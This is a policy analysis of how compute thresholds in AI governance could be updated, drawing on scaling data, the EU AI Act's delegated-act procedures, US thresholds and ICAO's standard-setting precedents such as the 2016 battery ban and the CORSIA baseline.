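Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss also leaves out everything after pretraining. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while their capabilities improved enormously. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks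 and is rewarded for good results. The scores appear to be from Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which a 22-point gap corresponds to about a year and a half of progress at the frontier.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tries to measure this more generally. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed pretraining loss still rose about half as fast as the capability of the best such models, with a range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. A compute threshold would work somewhat better than a limit on loss, because it can count the compute used in reinforcement learning, but it would miss gains from inference and from post-training that uses little compute.

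In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 FLOP. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes post-training and considers it bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring compute. A reply points out that the largest models may have used more, since Anthropic said only "most". Still, some of the most capable models of 2026 used less than a quarter of the compute that Grok-3 used in early 2025.

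### Three ways to adjust the number

Erben and colleagues compare three ways of keeping a threshold current. One is an automatic formula, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. It needs no meeting or vote, but a single release can move the threshold a long way. Before Grok-3, the largest run on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have put the threshold at 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25, and the rules would no longer have covered GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B.

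The study also suggests basing the formula on the general growth trend, which would be steadier. But if the trend started from Grok-3 and grew 4.5-fold a year, the expected largest training run by December 2026 would be about 7 × 10^27 FLOP and the threshold 7 × 10^26. Most of that year's Claude models would fall well below that threshold. Neither version of the formula accounts for algorithms that achieve more with less compute.

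Fixed reviews, once or twice a year, leave time to consult companies and outside experts and to study evaluation results. Erben and colleagues would set the number for a six-month interval high enough to allow for a doubling of compute before the next review. However, developers can schedule their work around the known dates, and any response to an unexpected breakthrough has to wait until the next review.

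The third option is ongoing assessment by an expert body, such as a scientific panel or a dedicated office, which can change the threshold when the evidence changes. Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer it. A permanent body can continuously track how compute relates to capability and might notice a shift that a periodic review would miss. Its staff develop expertise that a committee convened twice a year would not have. It can also respond quickly to a breakthrough and gives authorities in other countries a point of contact.

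The drawbacks are that such a body needs money and skilled people, and that developers may face new obligations at short notice. Companies could also time their disclosures to influence the threshold, though that is a risk with all three methods. To make changes more predictable, the study suggests setting a minimum interval between them, with an emergency procedure for real surprises, and publishing forecasts of future thresholds.

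Erben and colleagues' preference supports an interim power less strongly than it may seem to. Their study's summary recommends reviews twice a year, informed by the expert body's assessment, which is closer to a mix of the second and third options. They were also writing about a regulator inside the EU's legal system, where a legislature has already agreed to the law and courts can review the regulator's actions. And they admit that they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier.

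### Days, months or years

A procedure that takes years is too slow by any of these figures. After a two-year delay, the threshold is out of date by a factor of 6 if compute growth slows to the growth rate of chip sales, and by a factor of 20 or 25 if it continues as before.

Ordinary growth doesn't require the power to change the threshold within days, either. At 4.5-fold a year, the largest runs grow by about 3% in a week and 13% in a month. They take five and a half months to double, and two honest estimates of the same run can differ by a factor of two. A body that adjusted the number every month to follow the trend would mostly be making changes too small for inspectors to check. A cycle of about six months fits the data, and it could be shorter if the acceleration in pretraining loss continues.

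The main reason to act within days would be a sudden discovery, such as a test showing that a model well below the threshold has dangerous abilities. A frontier training run usually takes two to six months, so an order issued within a few weeks could still reach most of the large runs under way, but it would be too late for small runs on big clusters. At full speed, 100,000 H100 chips perform 3 × 10^23 FLOP in less than an hour, so with a limit that low, only approval in advance, as in MIRI's draft, gives any protection.

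Quick legal powers are also of little use to a body that learns of new developments late. The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss happened in February 2026, but the public didn't learn of it until November. A Director-General with a thirty-day emergency power would have had no reason to use it during those nine months unless the treaty also required developers to report such data.

The measurements also don't determine who should set the threshold. A council of states could keep up with fivefold growth if it met every three months, had good technical advice and used a voting rule that produced decisions. Giving experts an interim power helps when the council can't agree, or when evidence arrives too long before its next meeting.

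## The European Commission's power over the 10^25 threshold

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can already change the AI Act's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP without a new law. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, objects. The procedure normally takes three to six months after the Commission adopts a new number, which is fast enough to keep up with the growth of training runs. Yet the threshold appears to have stayed at 10^25 since the Act entered into force in August 2024.

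Of the kinds of treaty body that could issue a threshold, a secretariat is the most similar to the Commission. The Commission has a permanent staff, including the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models. But its leaders are politicians, one from each member state, so it is less purely technical than the Director-General's office in MIRI's draft.

### What the number does

The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online edition of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to meet the first condition.

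The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, can contest the model's classification. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model stays classified as having systemic risk.

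A company might use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that turns out no better than older ones trained with a tenth of the compute. The company could then submit its test results and ask the Commission to exempt the model. But the Commission depends heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk reports that in November 2026 several civil society groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including those about compute.

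The threshold only creates a presumption, so an outdated number does less harm than it would in a treaty that bans training. If the number is too low, a provider can seek an exemption, and if it is too high, the Commission can designate a model individually. Under a ban with neither remedy, any error in the number would directly harm developers or public safety.

### From a new number to a binding one

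Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" change the threshold "when necessary" for it to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this by delegated act, an EU measure that amends non-essential parts of a law. The article gives two examples of relevant developments: better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold, and more efficient hardware, which can be a reason to raise it.

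On the whole, the Act favours raising the threshold over time. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the class of models that have them is supposed to move with the frontier. The European Commission's published answers about the Act similarly describe the purpose of an update as continuing to "single out the most advanced models". The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, complicates this a little because it states that thresholds should be strong predictors of capability and risk. The Commission could also keep 10^25 and add further thresholds beside it.

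The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission consults experts whom each member state has designated. It has to hear them but not to follow their advice.
2. It adopts the delegated act and immediately notifies the Parliament and the Council.
3. The two institutions have three months to object. Either can extend this period by another three months, and they can end it early if both tell the Commission that they won't object.
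4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. If either does, it never takes effect.

Suppose the Commission adopted a threshold of 10^26 FLOP on 7 December 2026 and notified both institutions that day. The threshold could apply from about 7 March 2027, or from about 7 June if one of them extended the period. Until it applied, a provider with a model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP would still have to notify the Commission and meet the extra duties. At 4.5-fold annual growth, the largest training runs would be 1.5 to 2.1 times larger when the threshold took effect than when it was adopted, so it would already be slightly out of date but still usable.

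A delegated act has no effect while politicians consider it and then lasts indefinitely, so the Commission's power is not an interim one. As with an interim value, though, the new threshold stands if politicians do not object.

It is hard to gather enough votes to block a delegated act. Under the EU treaties, the Parliament can object only with a majority of all its members, which is 361 of 720, so an absence has the same effect as a vote for the Commission. The Council needs at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population. In July 2022, 278 members of the Parliament voted to object to a delegated act that classed some gas and nuclear projects as sustainable investments. This was short of the 353 votes required at the time, so the act went ahead.

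Either the Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power itself at any time. The Commission received it for five years from 1 August 2024, and it renews automatically unless one of the two institutions opposes this at least three months before the period ends. The Commission has to report on the delegation at least nine months before the period ends, which is about the start of November 2028.

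Revocation, however, leaves existing delegated acts in force. If the Parliament came to regret a new threshold after the objection period had ended, it could stop the Commission from changing the number again but couldn't restore the old one. Restoring it would take new legislation, which normally only the Commission can propose. A treaty could avoid this problem by allowing states to cancel an expert body's number at any time.

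### Two faster procedures the Act leaves out

EU law has two procedures that come much closer to an interim power. One is the urgent delegated act, for which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission adopted a standard clause in a 2016 agreement on better law-making. The act enters into force without delay and applies as long as neither the Parliament nor the Council objects. The Commission must explain the urgency and must repeal the act immediately if either institution objects. The EU's law on exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, includes such a procedure so that the Commission can quickly remove a destination from a general export licence.

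The other is the immediately applicable implementing act. Implementing acts normally lay down uniform conditions for carrying out a law, and a committee of member-state representatives checks them first. Under Article 8 of Regulation 182/2011, the Commission can adopt one in an emergency before the committee has seen it, but must then submit it to the committee within 14 days. If the examination procedure applies, which is the stricter of the committee's two procedures, the Commission must repeal the act at once if the committee's opinion is negative. The act can last no longer than six months unless the underlying law provides otherwise.

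The Commission can use either procedure only where a law provides for it, and the AI Act provides for neither for changing the compute threshold. Article 51(3) mentions only delegated acts under Article 97, which has no urgency clause. An implementing act could not change the threshold anyway, because the threshold is in the Act's text and the EU treaties do not allow implementing acts to amend a law's text.

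The table shows what would happen under each procedure if the Commission lowered the threshold from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP on day 0 and nobody objected. For the urgent procedures, it also assumes a law that allowed them.

| Procedure | Threshold on day 10 | Threshold on day 150 | Threshold on day 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delegated act, objection period not extended | 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 |
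| Urgent delegated act | 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 |
| Immediately applicable implementing act, not replaced | 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | 10^25 |

The implementing act works much like the thirty-day order in MIRI's draft, but it can last about six times as long. The urgent delegated act gives the Commission more power, because the threshold it sets stays in force if the politicians do nothing. The EU legislature, which is ordinarily cautious, has granted both kinds of power in other fields. This weakens the claim that binding states first and asking them afterwards is outlandish.

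EU lawmakers recently had an opportunity to speed up the AI Act's procedure but did not take it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended Article 97 to give the Commission two more powers. It kept the power over the compute threshold on the same terms, with three months for objections and no urgency clause. The same regulation amends the EU's law on machinery, where the objection period is only two months, with a possible extension of two more.

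### Quick decisions about single models

The Commission can act faster on individual models. Article 52 lets it designate a model as presenting systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The Commission applies criteria from an annex to the Act, such as the number of parameters, the size of the data set, test results and the number of users. The Parliament and the Council have no objection period for such a decision.

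If tests showed that a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP had dangerous abilities, the Commission could therefore designate that model without changing the threshold. After six months, the provider could ask for a reassessment if it had new reasons, and if the Commission refused, it could ask again six months later. Article 52 gives no equivalent right to a provider whose model exceeded 10^25 FLOP and whose arguments the Commission rejected.

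Designation suits a dangerous model that has already been found, but it doesn't fully replace a lower threshold. The Commission can designate only models it knows about, whereas a lower threshold would oblige every provider above it to notify the Commission, including those still planning a training run. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, early notification is feasible because developers must allocate compute for training well in advance.

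The scientific panel can start this process but not decide its outcome. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, the Commission selects the experts, who must be independent of AI providers, take instructions from nobody and publish declarations of their interests. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but doesn't have to.

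A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). One third of the members (20 of 60) can authorise a request for the Commission to demand information from a provider, but the AI Office may refuse the request. The panel also advises on how to classify and evaluate models. It could publish an opinion that 10^25 is the wrong number, but it can only advise, and has no formal right to put a new number to a vote or bring one into force.

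The panel did not exist for most of the Act's history. The Commission opened applications in June 2025 and announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026, ten months after the duties of general-purpose model providers began to apply. The panel now has the expertise to advise on a threshold. The Commission lists compute measurement among the members' fields, and on 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, self-improving AI systems and the monitoring of models.

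### A second number, set by guidelines

The articles of the Act give no compute figure for deciding which models count as general-purpose in the first place, so the Commission supplied one in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. A model generally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, audio, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens would be just above that figure. Providers of such models have documentation and transparency duties, but not the extra duties that come with systemic risk.

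The Commission issued this number without an objection period, and it took effect two weeks before the duties began. The guidelines are not binding, but as the law firm Slaughter and May notes, they will guide enforcement. An official notice published the day before the duties began made the number look like a rule. It states that general-purpose models "are defined as" those trained with over 10^23 FLOP that can generate language (reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*).

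A provider could still ignore the figure and argue that its model is not general-purpose. But since the Commission publishes the figure and enforces the Act, most companies will find it safer to comply. A treaty secretariat that inspected training runs could gain similar influence just by publishing the figure it intended to use, even if the treaty gave it only an advisory role. Drafters who want to keep experts from setting thresholds would also have to restrict the guidance those experts can publish.

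The Commission can't change the 10^25 figure in this way, because the figure is in the Act itself. It can still affect which models exceed the threshold, because the guidelines also explain how providers should estimate training compute.

### The record up to December 2026

A year after gaining power over the threshold, the Commission seemed about to use it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported on 30 July that on 18 September the Commission would brief the member states' representatives on the AI Board about its plans. Some governments wanted a higher number, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who has since joined the scientific panel, also supported a revision. The Commission preferred to keep the revision separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

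A review of the compute threshold was still on the Commission's agenda in February 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note that listed the review among the year's priorities. The first item on that list was a set of procedural rules for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models. The criteria for systemic risk were on a separate list of "de-prioritised" items. A review is a weaker commitment than an update, since the Commission could decide to keep the current number.

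Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by 9 April the Commission had still not promised to change the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to. Observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months. Bertuzzi calls the issue an early test of whether the Act can keep up with the market while remaining predictable for companies.

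The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July without changing Article 51, Article 52 or the articles on the scientific panel's role and alerts. The consolidated law of that date still contains the figure of 10^25. The Commission's powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August. The agenda for the AI Board's meeting on 18 November included recent technological developments and rules for testing autonomous vehicles, but Uuk's summary of the meeting mentions no new threshold.

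There is no sign that the Commission had adopted a delegated act on the threshold by early December 2026. If it had adopted one since early September, the three-month objection period would still be running, unless Parliament and the Council had both waived it. The threshold in force is therefore almost certainly still 10^25.

The threshold has gone 28 months without a change. At 4.5-fold growth a year, the largest training runs would have become about 33 times larger in that time. The objection period caused none of this delay, because it starts only when the Commission adopts an act, and an urgency clause would not have helped either. The Commission could have changed the threshold quickly enough but did not, so faster procedures alone will not keep a treaty's threshold up to date.

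The Commission may have had good reasons to wait. Companies were preparing for enforcement to begin in August 2026, and a change shortly before then would have disrupted their plans. Raising the threshold to 10^26, the most popular alternative and the one Erben and colleagues recommended, would also have left most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models outside the presumption, so the Commission would have had to assess whether to designate each of them.

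The Digital Omnibus shows that a legislature isn't always slower than an executive. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it was law eight months later. Lawmakers had to finish before 2 August 2026, when the rules for high-risk AI systems that they wanted to postpone were due to apply. Article 51(3) sets no deadline and leaves the Commission to judge when a change is "necessary".

A fixed date would also make the duty easier to enforce. The EU's 2012 law on biocides, such as disinfectants and pest-control products, required the Commission to adopt scientific criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals by 13 December 2013. When the Commission missed the date, Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had failed in its duty. A government that brought a similar case over the compute threshold would first have to show that an update had become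 necessary. Treaty drafters could avoid this problem by requiring the expert body to review the threshold every six months and to publish its reasons whenever it leaves the number unchanged.

### Provisional and advisory numbers in the United States

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set an interim threshold. It told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report to the government. Until the Secretary did so, developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The president thus set the provisional number and left the lasting one to the department with the technical staff, which is the reverse of giving experts the power to set interim thresholds.

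The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that kept the 10^26 figure, but it had not completed the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then the provisional number had applied for almost 15 months, and it was never replaced. The order had set no end date for the number, so the only effect of the department's delay was that the number stayed the same.

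California gives its experts less power. Its law SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, also applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition. One factor it must consider is whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them. Under SB 53, unlike the vetoed SB 1047, only the legislature can change the threshold, by passing a new law. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

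## How the aviation organisation ICAO sets technical standards

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, changes its technical rules without asking each state to ratify them. A council of member states adopts a new standard, which takes effect unless a majority of all member states object in time. Proposals for an international AI body often use ICAO as a model because its procedure has worked for decades on subjects at least as technical as training compute. But governments make the final decisions at ICAO by vote, and experts mostly advise them.

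### From a proposal to a standard

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, gives ICAO an Assembly of all member states, which meets at least once every three years. The Assembly elects the Council, a permanent body that now has 36 member states. The Council appoints the Air Navigation Commission, which has nineteen members, according to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission*. Members must have suitable experience in aeronautics, but governments nominate the candidates.

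Article 37 lists the subjects on which ICAO adopts standards, such as air traffic control, pilots' licences and airworthiness, and adds any other matter concerning the safety, regularity or efficiency of air navigation. Under Article 57 the Commission considers changes and recommends them to the Council, which has the power to adopt them under Article 54. The standards form annexes to the Convention. ICAO has more than 12,000 standards, counting less strict "recommended practices" and operating procedures.

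A proposal usually starts in a specialist panel. The Commission reviews it, sends it to governments and international organisations for comment, reviews it again and passes it to the Council. The Council adopts it by a two-thirds vote, which is 24 of its 36 members, so 13 members can block it. Under Article 90, the standard takes effect after about three months, or longer if the Council allows more time, unless a majority of all ICAO member states register disapproval before then.

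According to ICAO, a standard typically takes about two years to go from first proposal to adoption. A standard that the Council adopts in March usually takes effect in July and applies from November, so the whole process takes about two years and eight months. If the largest AI training runs grew 4.5-fold a year, they would become about 55 times as large in that time.

Amending the Convention itself is far slower. In October 2016 the Assembly approved amendments that would enlarge the Council to 40 states and the Commission to 21 members. The amendments need 128 ratifications, and almost ten years later the Council still had 36 members.

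### What a state can do about a standard it dislikes

Governments can stop a standard under Article 90 only if 97 of them object within a few months, and a government that does nothing counts as agreeing. They appear never to have done so. This is weak evidence that members agree with everything the Council adopts, because governments comment on the draft before adoption, and a state that still dislikes the standard has an easier remedy than finding 96 allies.

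Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard if it finds compliance impracticable or thinks a different rule is necessary. The state must notify ICAO of the "difference" between its practice and the standard, within 60 days of adoption if the standard is an amended one. The Council then informs all the other states. No one has to approve the difference, and the national rule can be looser or stricter than the standard.

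States do not always report where they depart from ICAO's standards. ICAO's safety audits have for years found states without a working system for identifying and reporting these differences, and the Assembly has repeatedly reminded members of their duty to report them. A state that has reported no differences may therefore still not comply. In aviation, an inspector or a foreign regulator may notice the gap later, but if a state exceeded a compute limit without reporting it, the model could be finished before anyone noticed.

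A state can file a difference without penalty, but falling below a standard can restrict where its aircraft and pilots may fly. Under Article 33, other countries must recognise a state's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates only if its requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. If an aircraft or pilot falls short, the certificate must list the shortcomings, and Article 40 then bars them from international flights unless each country they enter gives permission. An airline that wants to fly abroad therefore has good reason to press its government to comply.

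A government can change the rules for flying in its own airspace, but it cannot opt out of the Council's rules over the high seas. Article 12 provides that the rules of the air in force there "shall be those established under this Convention", so its airlines must follow them.

### The battery ban of 2016

Some of ICAO's rules change much faster than its annexes. Lithium-ion batteries can catch fire by themselves, and US Federal Aviation Administration tests showed that gases from overheating batteries can explode and disable a cargo hold's fire suppression. Lowy (2016) reports in *UN panel agrees to ban battery shipments on airliners* that, since 2006, fires that investigators thought batteries had started or made worse had destroyed three cargo jets and killed four pilots.

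ICAO first used a temporary rule in February 2013, after two battery fires on Boeing 787s. It withdrew an exemption that had let passenger aircraft carry lithium-ion aircraft batteries of up to 35 kg as cargo. According to AIN's *ICAO Moves To Suspend Battery Exemptions* (2013), the interim amendment came on 13 February, and final approval by the full Council was expected in March. This is the closest ICAO parallel to an interim compute threshold, because the restriction came before the full Council's vote. The change was small, though, because the exemption was only two months old.

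Organisations representing airline pilots and aircraft manufacturers later asked for a general ban on these batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft. On 28 October 2015, ICAO's Dangerous Goods Panel, an expert panel on which trade groups had votes alongside countries, rejected the ban by 11 votes to 7. Claims Journal's *UN Panel Rejects Rechargable Battery Ban on Air Shipments Despite Fire Risk* (2015) reports that the United States, Russia, Brazil, China and Spain voted for the ban, as did the pilots' and manufacturers' organisations. Ten countries voted against it, including Canada, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, as did the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines.

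*Battery Ban Recommended* (Jackman, 2016) reports that the majority thought milder measures would make the risk acceptable and hurt world trade less than a ban would. The panel recommended that shippers charge batteries to no more than 30% of capacity, while the battery industry wanted a limit of 55%. Opponents of the ban also feared it would lead to more undeclared shipments. ICAO (2015) defended the charge limit as "prudent enough" while engineers developed a standard for safer packaging.

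Three months later the Air Navigation Commission overruled the panel and recommended a ban that would end once new packaging provided an acceptable level of safety, according to Wings' *ICAO panel ponders banning battery shipments* (2016). The Rechargeable Battery Association called this an "unprecedented departure" from ICAO's procedures that overrode the panel's experts. The Council adopted the ban on 22 February 2016, and it took effect 39 days later, on 1 April. ICAO (2016) cited "extensive reviews" by the Commission and three panels, including those on flight operations and airworthiness.

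If the Dangerous Goods Panel had been able to issue an interim rule, there would have been no ban. Specialists in shipping dangerous goods focused on packaging and trade, while pilots and aircraft designers were more concerned about what a fire does to an aircraft. A treaty that gives experts power over a compute threshold makes a similar choice between perspectives when it specifies which experts.

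The Council could act this quickly because it amended the Technical Instructions, a detailed manual on dangerous goods, rather than an annex. Amendments to the manual do not go through the disapproval stage. The annex on dangerous goods requires states to ensure compliance with the manual, but they can still report differences. Lowy describes the ban as not binding, although most countries follow ICAO's standards.

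The Council's decision also affected what US regulators could do. In 2012, at the industry's request, Congress had forbidden the Transportation Department to issue battery rules stricter than ICAO's unless someone could show that batteries had started the fire in a crash. Fires usually destroy that evidence, so the department could not ban the shipments until ICAO did. An international compute threshold could likewise limit how strict national rules could be if a legislature tied its own law to it.

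At ICAO's request, the engineering association SAE International set up a committee in March 2016 to write the packaging standard, which ICAO expected by 2018. The committee grew to about 200 people, some 40 of them voting members. Its co-chairs were from Boeing and Recharge, a battery industry association, according to *SAE G27 Committee Update* (Ferguson and Johnson, 2024). The committee approved a standard in June 2024, and SAE International published it that October. It covers only cylindrical cells up to a certain size. *Implementation of the SAE Performance-Based Packaging Standard for Lithium Batteries* (Pfund, 2024), a paper for the Dangerous Goods Panel, called it "not suitable for broad application".

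The interim ban was therefore still in force eight and a half years after the Council adopted it, and ICAO does not seem to have lifted it since. The ban had no end date. It was meant to last until a condition was met, and meeting that condition proved much harder than anyone expected. An interim compute threshold that lasted until scientists had a reliable test for dangerous capabilities could also remain in force for many years. The Council, which had voted for the battery ban, could at least have ended it at any time.

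In 2026 ICAO used the manual again, for power banks. The Dangerous Goods Panel made its recommendations in October 2025, and the Commission endorsed them with some revisions. On 27 March 2026 the Council limited passengers to two power banks each and prohibited recharging them on board, with immediate effect. ICAO's *Amendment to the Technical Instructions for the Safe Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2026), the bulletin that explains the change, is dated eleven days later. The process took less than six months from the panel's meeting, about the time it takes for the compute used in the largest training runs to double.

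### A provisional baseline for airline emissions

In 2020 the Council changed a number that the Assembly had agreed, the emissions baseline for the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). The scheme, which the Assembly adopted in 2016, requires airlines on participating routes to buy carbon credits for emissions above the baseline. This was to be the average of emissions in 2019 and 2020. When the Covid-19 pandemic grounded most flights in 2020, that average fell sharply, and airlines faced a larger bill once traffic recovered.

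IATA began lobbying in April 2020 for a baseline of 2019 alone, according to AIN's *IATA, Green Lobby at Odds over New Baseline for Corsia* (2020). S&P Global reported IATA's estimate that the change could save the industry $15 billion. The EU's member states backed the request in June. Two sources told Lampert of Reuters that the United States also supported it, while China, Russia and India wanted more time to study it. On 30 June the Council agreed to use 2019 emissions for the pilot phase, from 2021 to 2023. It left the baseline for later years to a review by the member states, due at the 2022 Assembly.

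The Council relied on a safeguard clause in the Assembly's resolution. The clause allows adjustments if unforeseen circumstances threaten the scheme's sustainability or place an "inappropriate economic burden" on airlines (ICAO, 2020). ICAO argued that including 2020 would have made airlines offset more emissions although they were flying less, and that the states had not intended this in 2016.

In *ICAO Council Bows to Aviation Industry Request*, a statement for the Environmental Defense Fund, Petsonk objected that the Council had "arrogated" the decision to itself without consulting the more than 190 states that had adopted the scheme. This objection is slightly overstated, because those states had written the safeguard clause. But the clause's test is vague, and the Council judged for itself whether the pandemic met it. It is also hard to explain why the Council hurried, since airlines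 did not have to hand in credits for the pilot phase until January 2025, more than two years after the 2022 Assembly. Waiting for the Assembly would have left airlines uncertain about their costs, but they would not have had to pay under the old baseline first.

Campaigners warned that airlines would not have to offset any emissions for years. Gilles Dufrasne of Carbon Market Watch said in Agence Europe's *CORSIA, EU takes a position in favour of 2019 as baseline period* that emissions would probably stay below the 2019 level until 2023 or even 2025. They stayed below it throughout the three-year pilot phase, and no airline had to offset anything in that time.

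Before the 2022 Assembly, ICAO's environmental committee evaluated options for the baseline, and the Council received four. Environmental groups wanted to return to the original average, and IATA wanted to keep 2019, according to GreenAir News. Governments proposed 85% of 2019 emissions as a compromise. IATA first challenged this figure and then accepted it, as Reuters reported in *Changes to UN aviation emissions deal near approval*. The Assembly adopted the 85% baseline in October 2022 for the years from 2024 onwards.

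Suppose that international flights emitted 100 units in 2019 and 40 in 2020, and that emissions in some later year reached 90. The three baselines would have these effects:

| Baseline | Level | Emissions to offset |
|---|---|---|
| Original, average of 2019 and 2020 | 70 | 20 |
| Council's provisional baseline, 2019 alone | 100 | 0 |
| Assembly's baseline, 85% of 2019 | 85 | 5 |

The Assembly changed the Council's number, so the states as a whole kept real control. But the provisional number probably influenced the result. By 2022 airlines had been planning around the 2019 baseline for two years, and IATA could present anything lower as an extra cost, even though 85 was still well above the original 70 in this example. An interim compute threshold could give its supporters the same advantage in the council's later vote.

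The dispute continued at the 2025 Assembly, where China proposed revising the 85% baseline, according to ICAO, although the Council's periodic review had found the scheme on track.

### Closed meetings and industry votes

Most of what the public learned about the 2015 battery vote came from leaks. The Dangerous Goods Panel voted in secret, and officials gave the result to the Associated Press on condition of anonymity. The Loadstar describes how IATA then had to defend its vote in public. The Commission's January 2016 meeting was also behind closed doors. ICAO's announcements of the battery ban and the CORSIA baseline do not include a count of the Council's votes.

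Secrecy makes it harder to see how far a company's interests shape a country's vote. An aviation official told Lowy that the Dutch airline KLM had argued against the battery ban before a lower-level ICAO panel. The Dutch and French members of the Dangerous Goods Panel both voted against the ban, and a Franco-Dutch company owns both KLM and Air France. This doesn't prove that the airline decided either vote, since eight other countries voted the same way. Article 50 of the Chicago Convention restricts such conflicts of interest on the ICAO Council, where a state's representative may not be actively involved in running an international airline or have a financial interest in one. The rule doesn't cover the panel, where the airlines' own association could vote.

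Pilots and manufacturers wanted the battery ban, airlines disagreed among themselves, and battery makers opposed it. This division may be why the airlines' association and the battery makers won on the panel but lost in the Commission and the Council. Over the CORSIA baseline, the airlines' association faced only environmental groups and a few governments that wanted more time, and the Council granted its request within about three months.

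ICAO describes its process as "structured, transparent and multi-staged". It announced the power bank limits in *New power bank restrictions will safeguard international aviation*, emphasising that the Commission's "independent technical experts" had reviewed them before 36 states approved them. The claim of transparency is partly fair. ICAO publishes panel reports with the arguments on each side, and its *Thirtieth Meeting of the Dangerous Goods Panel* (2026) records what the Council or the Commission did with each recommendation. An outsider can usually find out why ICAO changed a rule, but not who voted for it. For a compute threshold, knowing who voted for a change would matter at least as much as knowing the reasons, because a government might want to move the threshold to benefit one or two companies.

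### How far the comparison holds

ICAO is good evidence that states will accept technical rules they did not vote for. A country outside the Council has no vote on a new standard, though Article 53 lets it join the discussion if the question especially affects its interests. If it does nothing, it is expected to comply.

The evidence that states will accept rules made by experts is much weaker. Neither the Air Navigation Commission nor the Secretary General, who runs ICAO's staff, can bring a standard into force, even for thirty days. In the terms used for AI treaties, the Commission has the power to propose, and the governing council acts provisionally. MIRI's draft gives its Director-General a stronger power than any expert at ICAO has under these procedures.

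The Commission has some power to delay amendments. In February 2026, under authority delegated by the Council, it held back a set of amendments on drones as "premature" until it had reviewed them more thoroughly. Article 55 also lets the Council give the Commission further duties and take them back at any time. An AI treaty could likewise let its council of states give its experts an interim power for a year or two, and withdraw it if they used it badly.

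Copying the opt-out in an AI treaty would be harder. When a state does not meet an aviation standard, other countries can refuse its aircraft, and the danger falls largely on its own passengers and crews. But people in other countries can use a trained AI model over the internet, and anyone who obtains its parameters can copy them. If sixty states accepted a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP and one filed a difference, developers could move their largest training runs there. The other states could refuse to sell that state chips, but the treaty would have to provide for this, and it would not help if the state already had enough chips.

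An opt-out would do less damage under rules like the EU's, which impose duties on developers of large models instead of banning the models. A developer in a country that had opted out would still have to follow the rules wherever it wanted customers. Access to foreign markets would be the reason to comply, much as it is in aviation. That incentive would not affect a government or company that wanted a model only for its own use.

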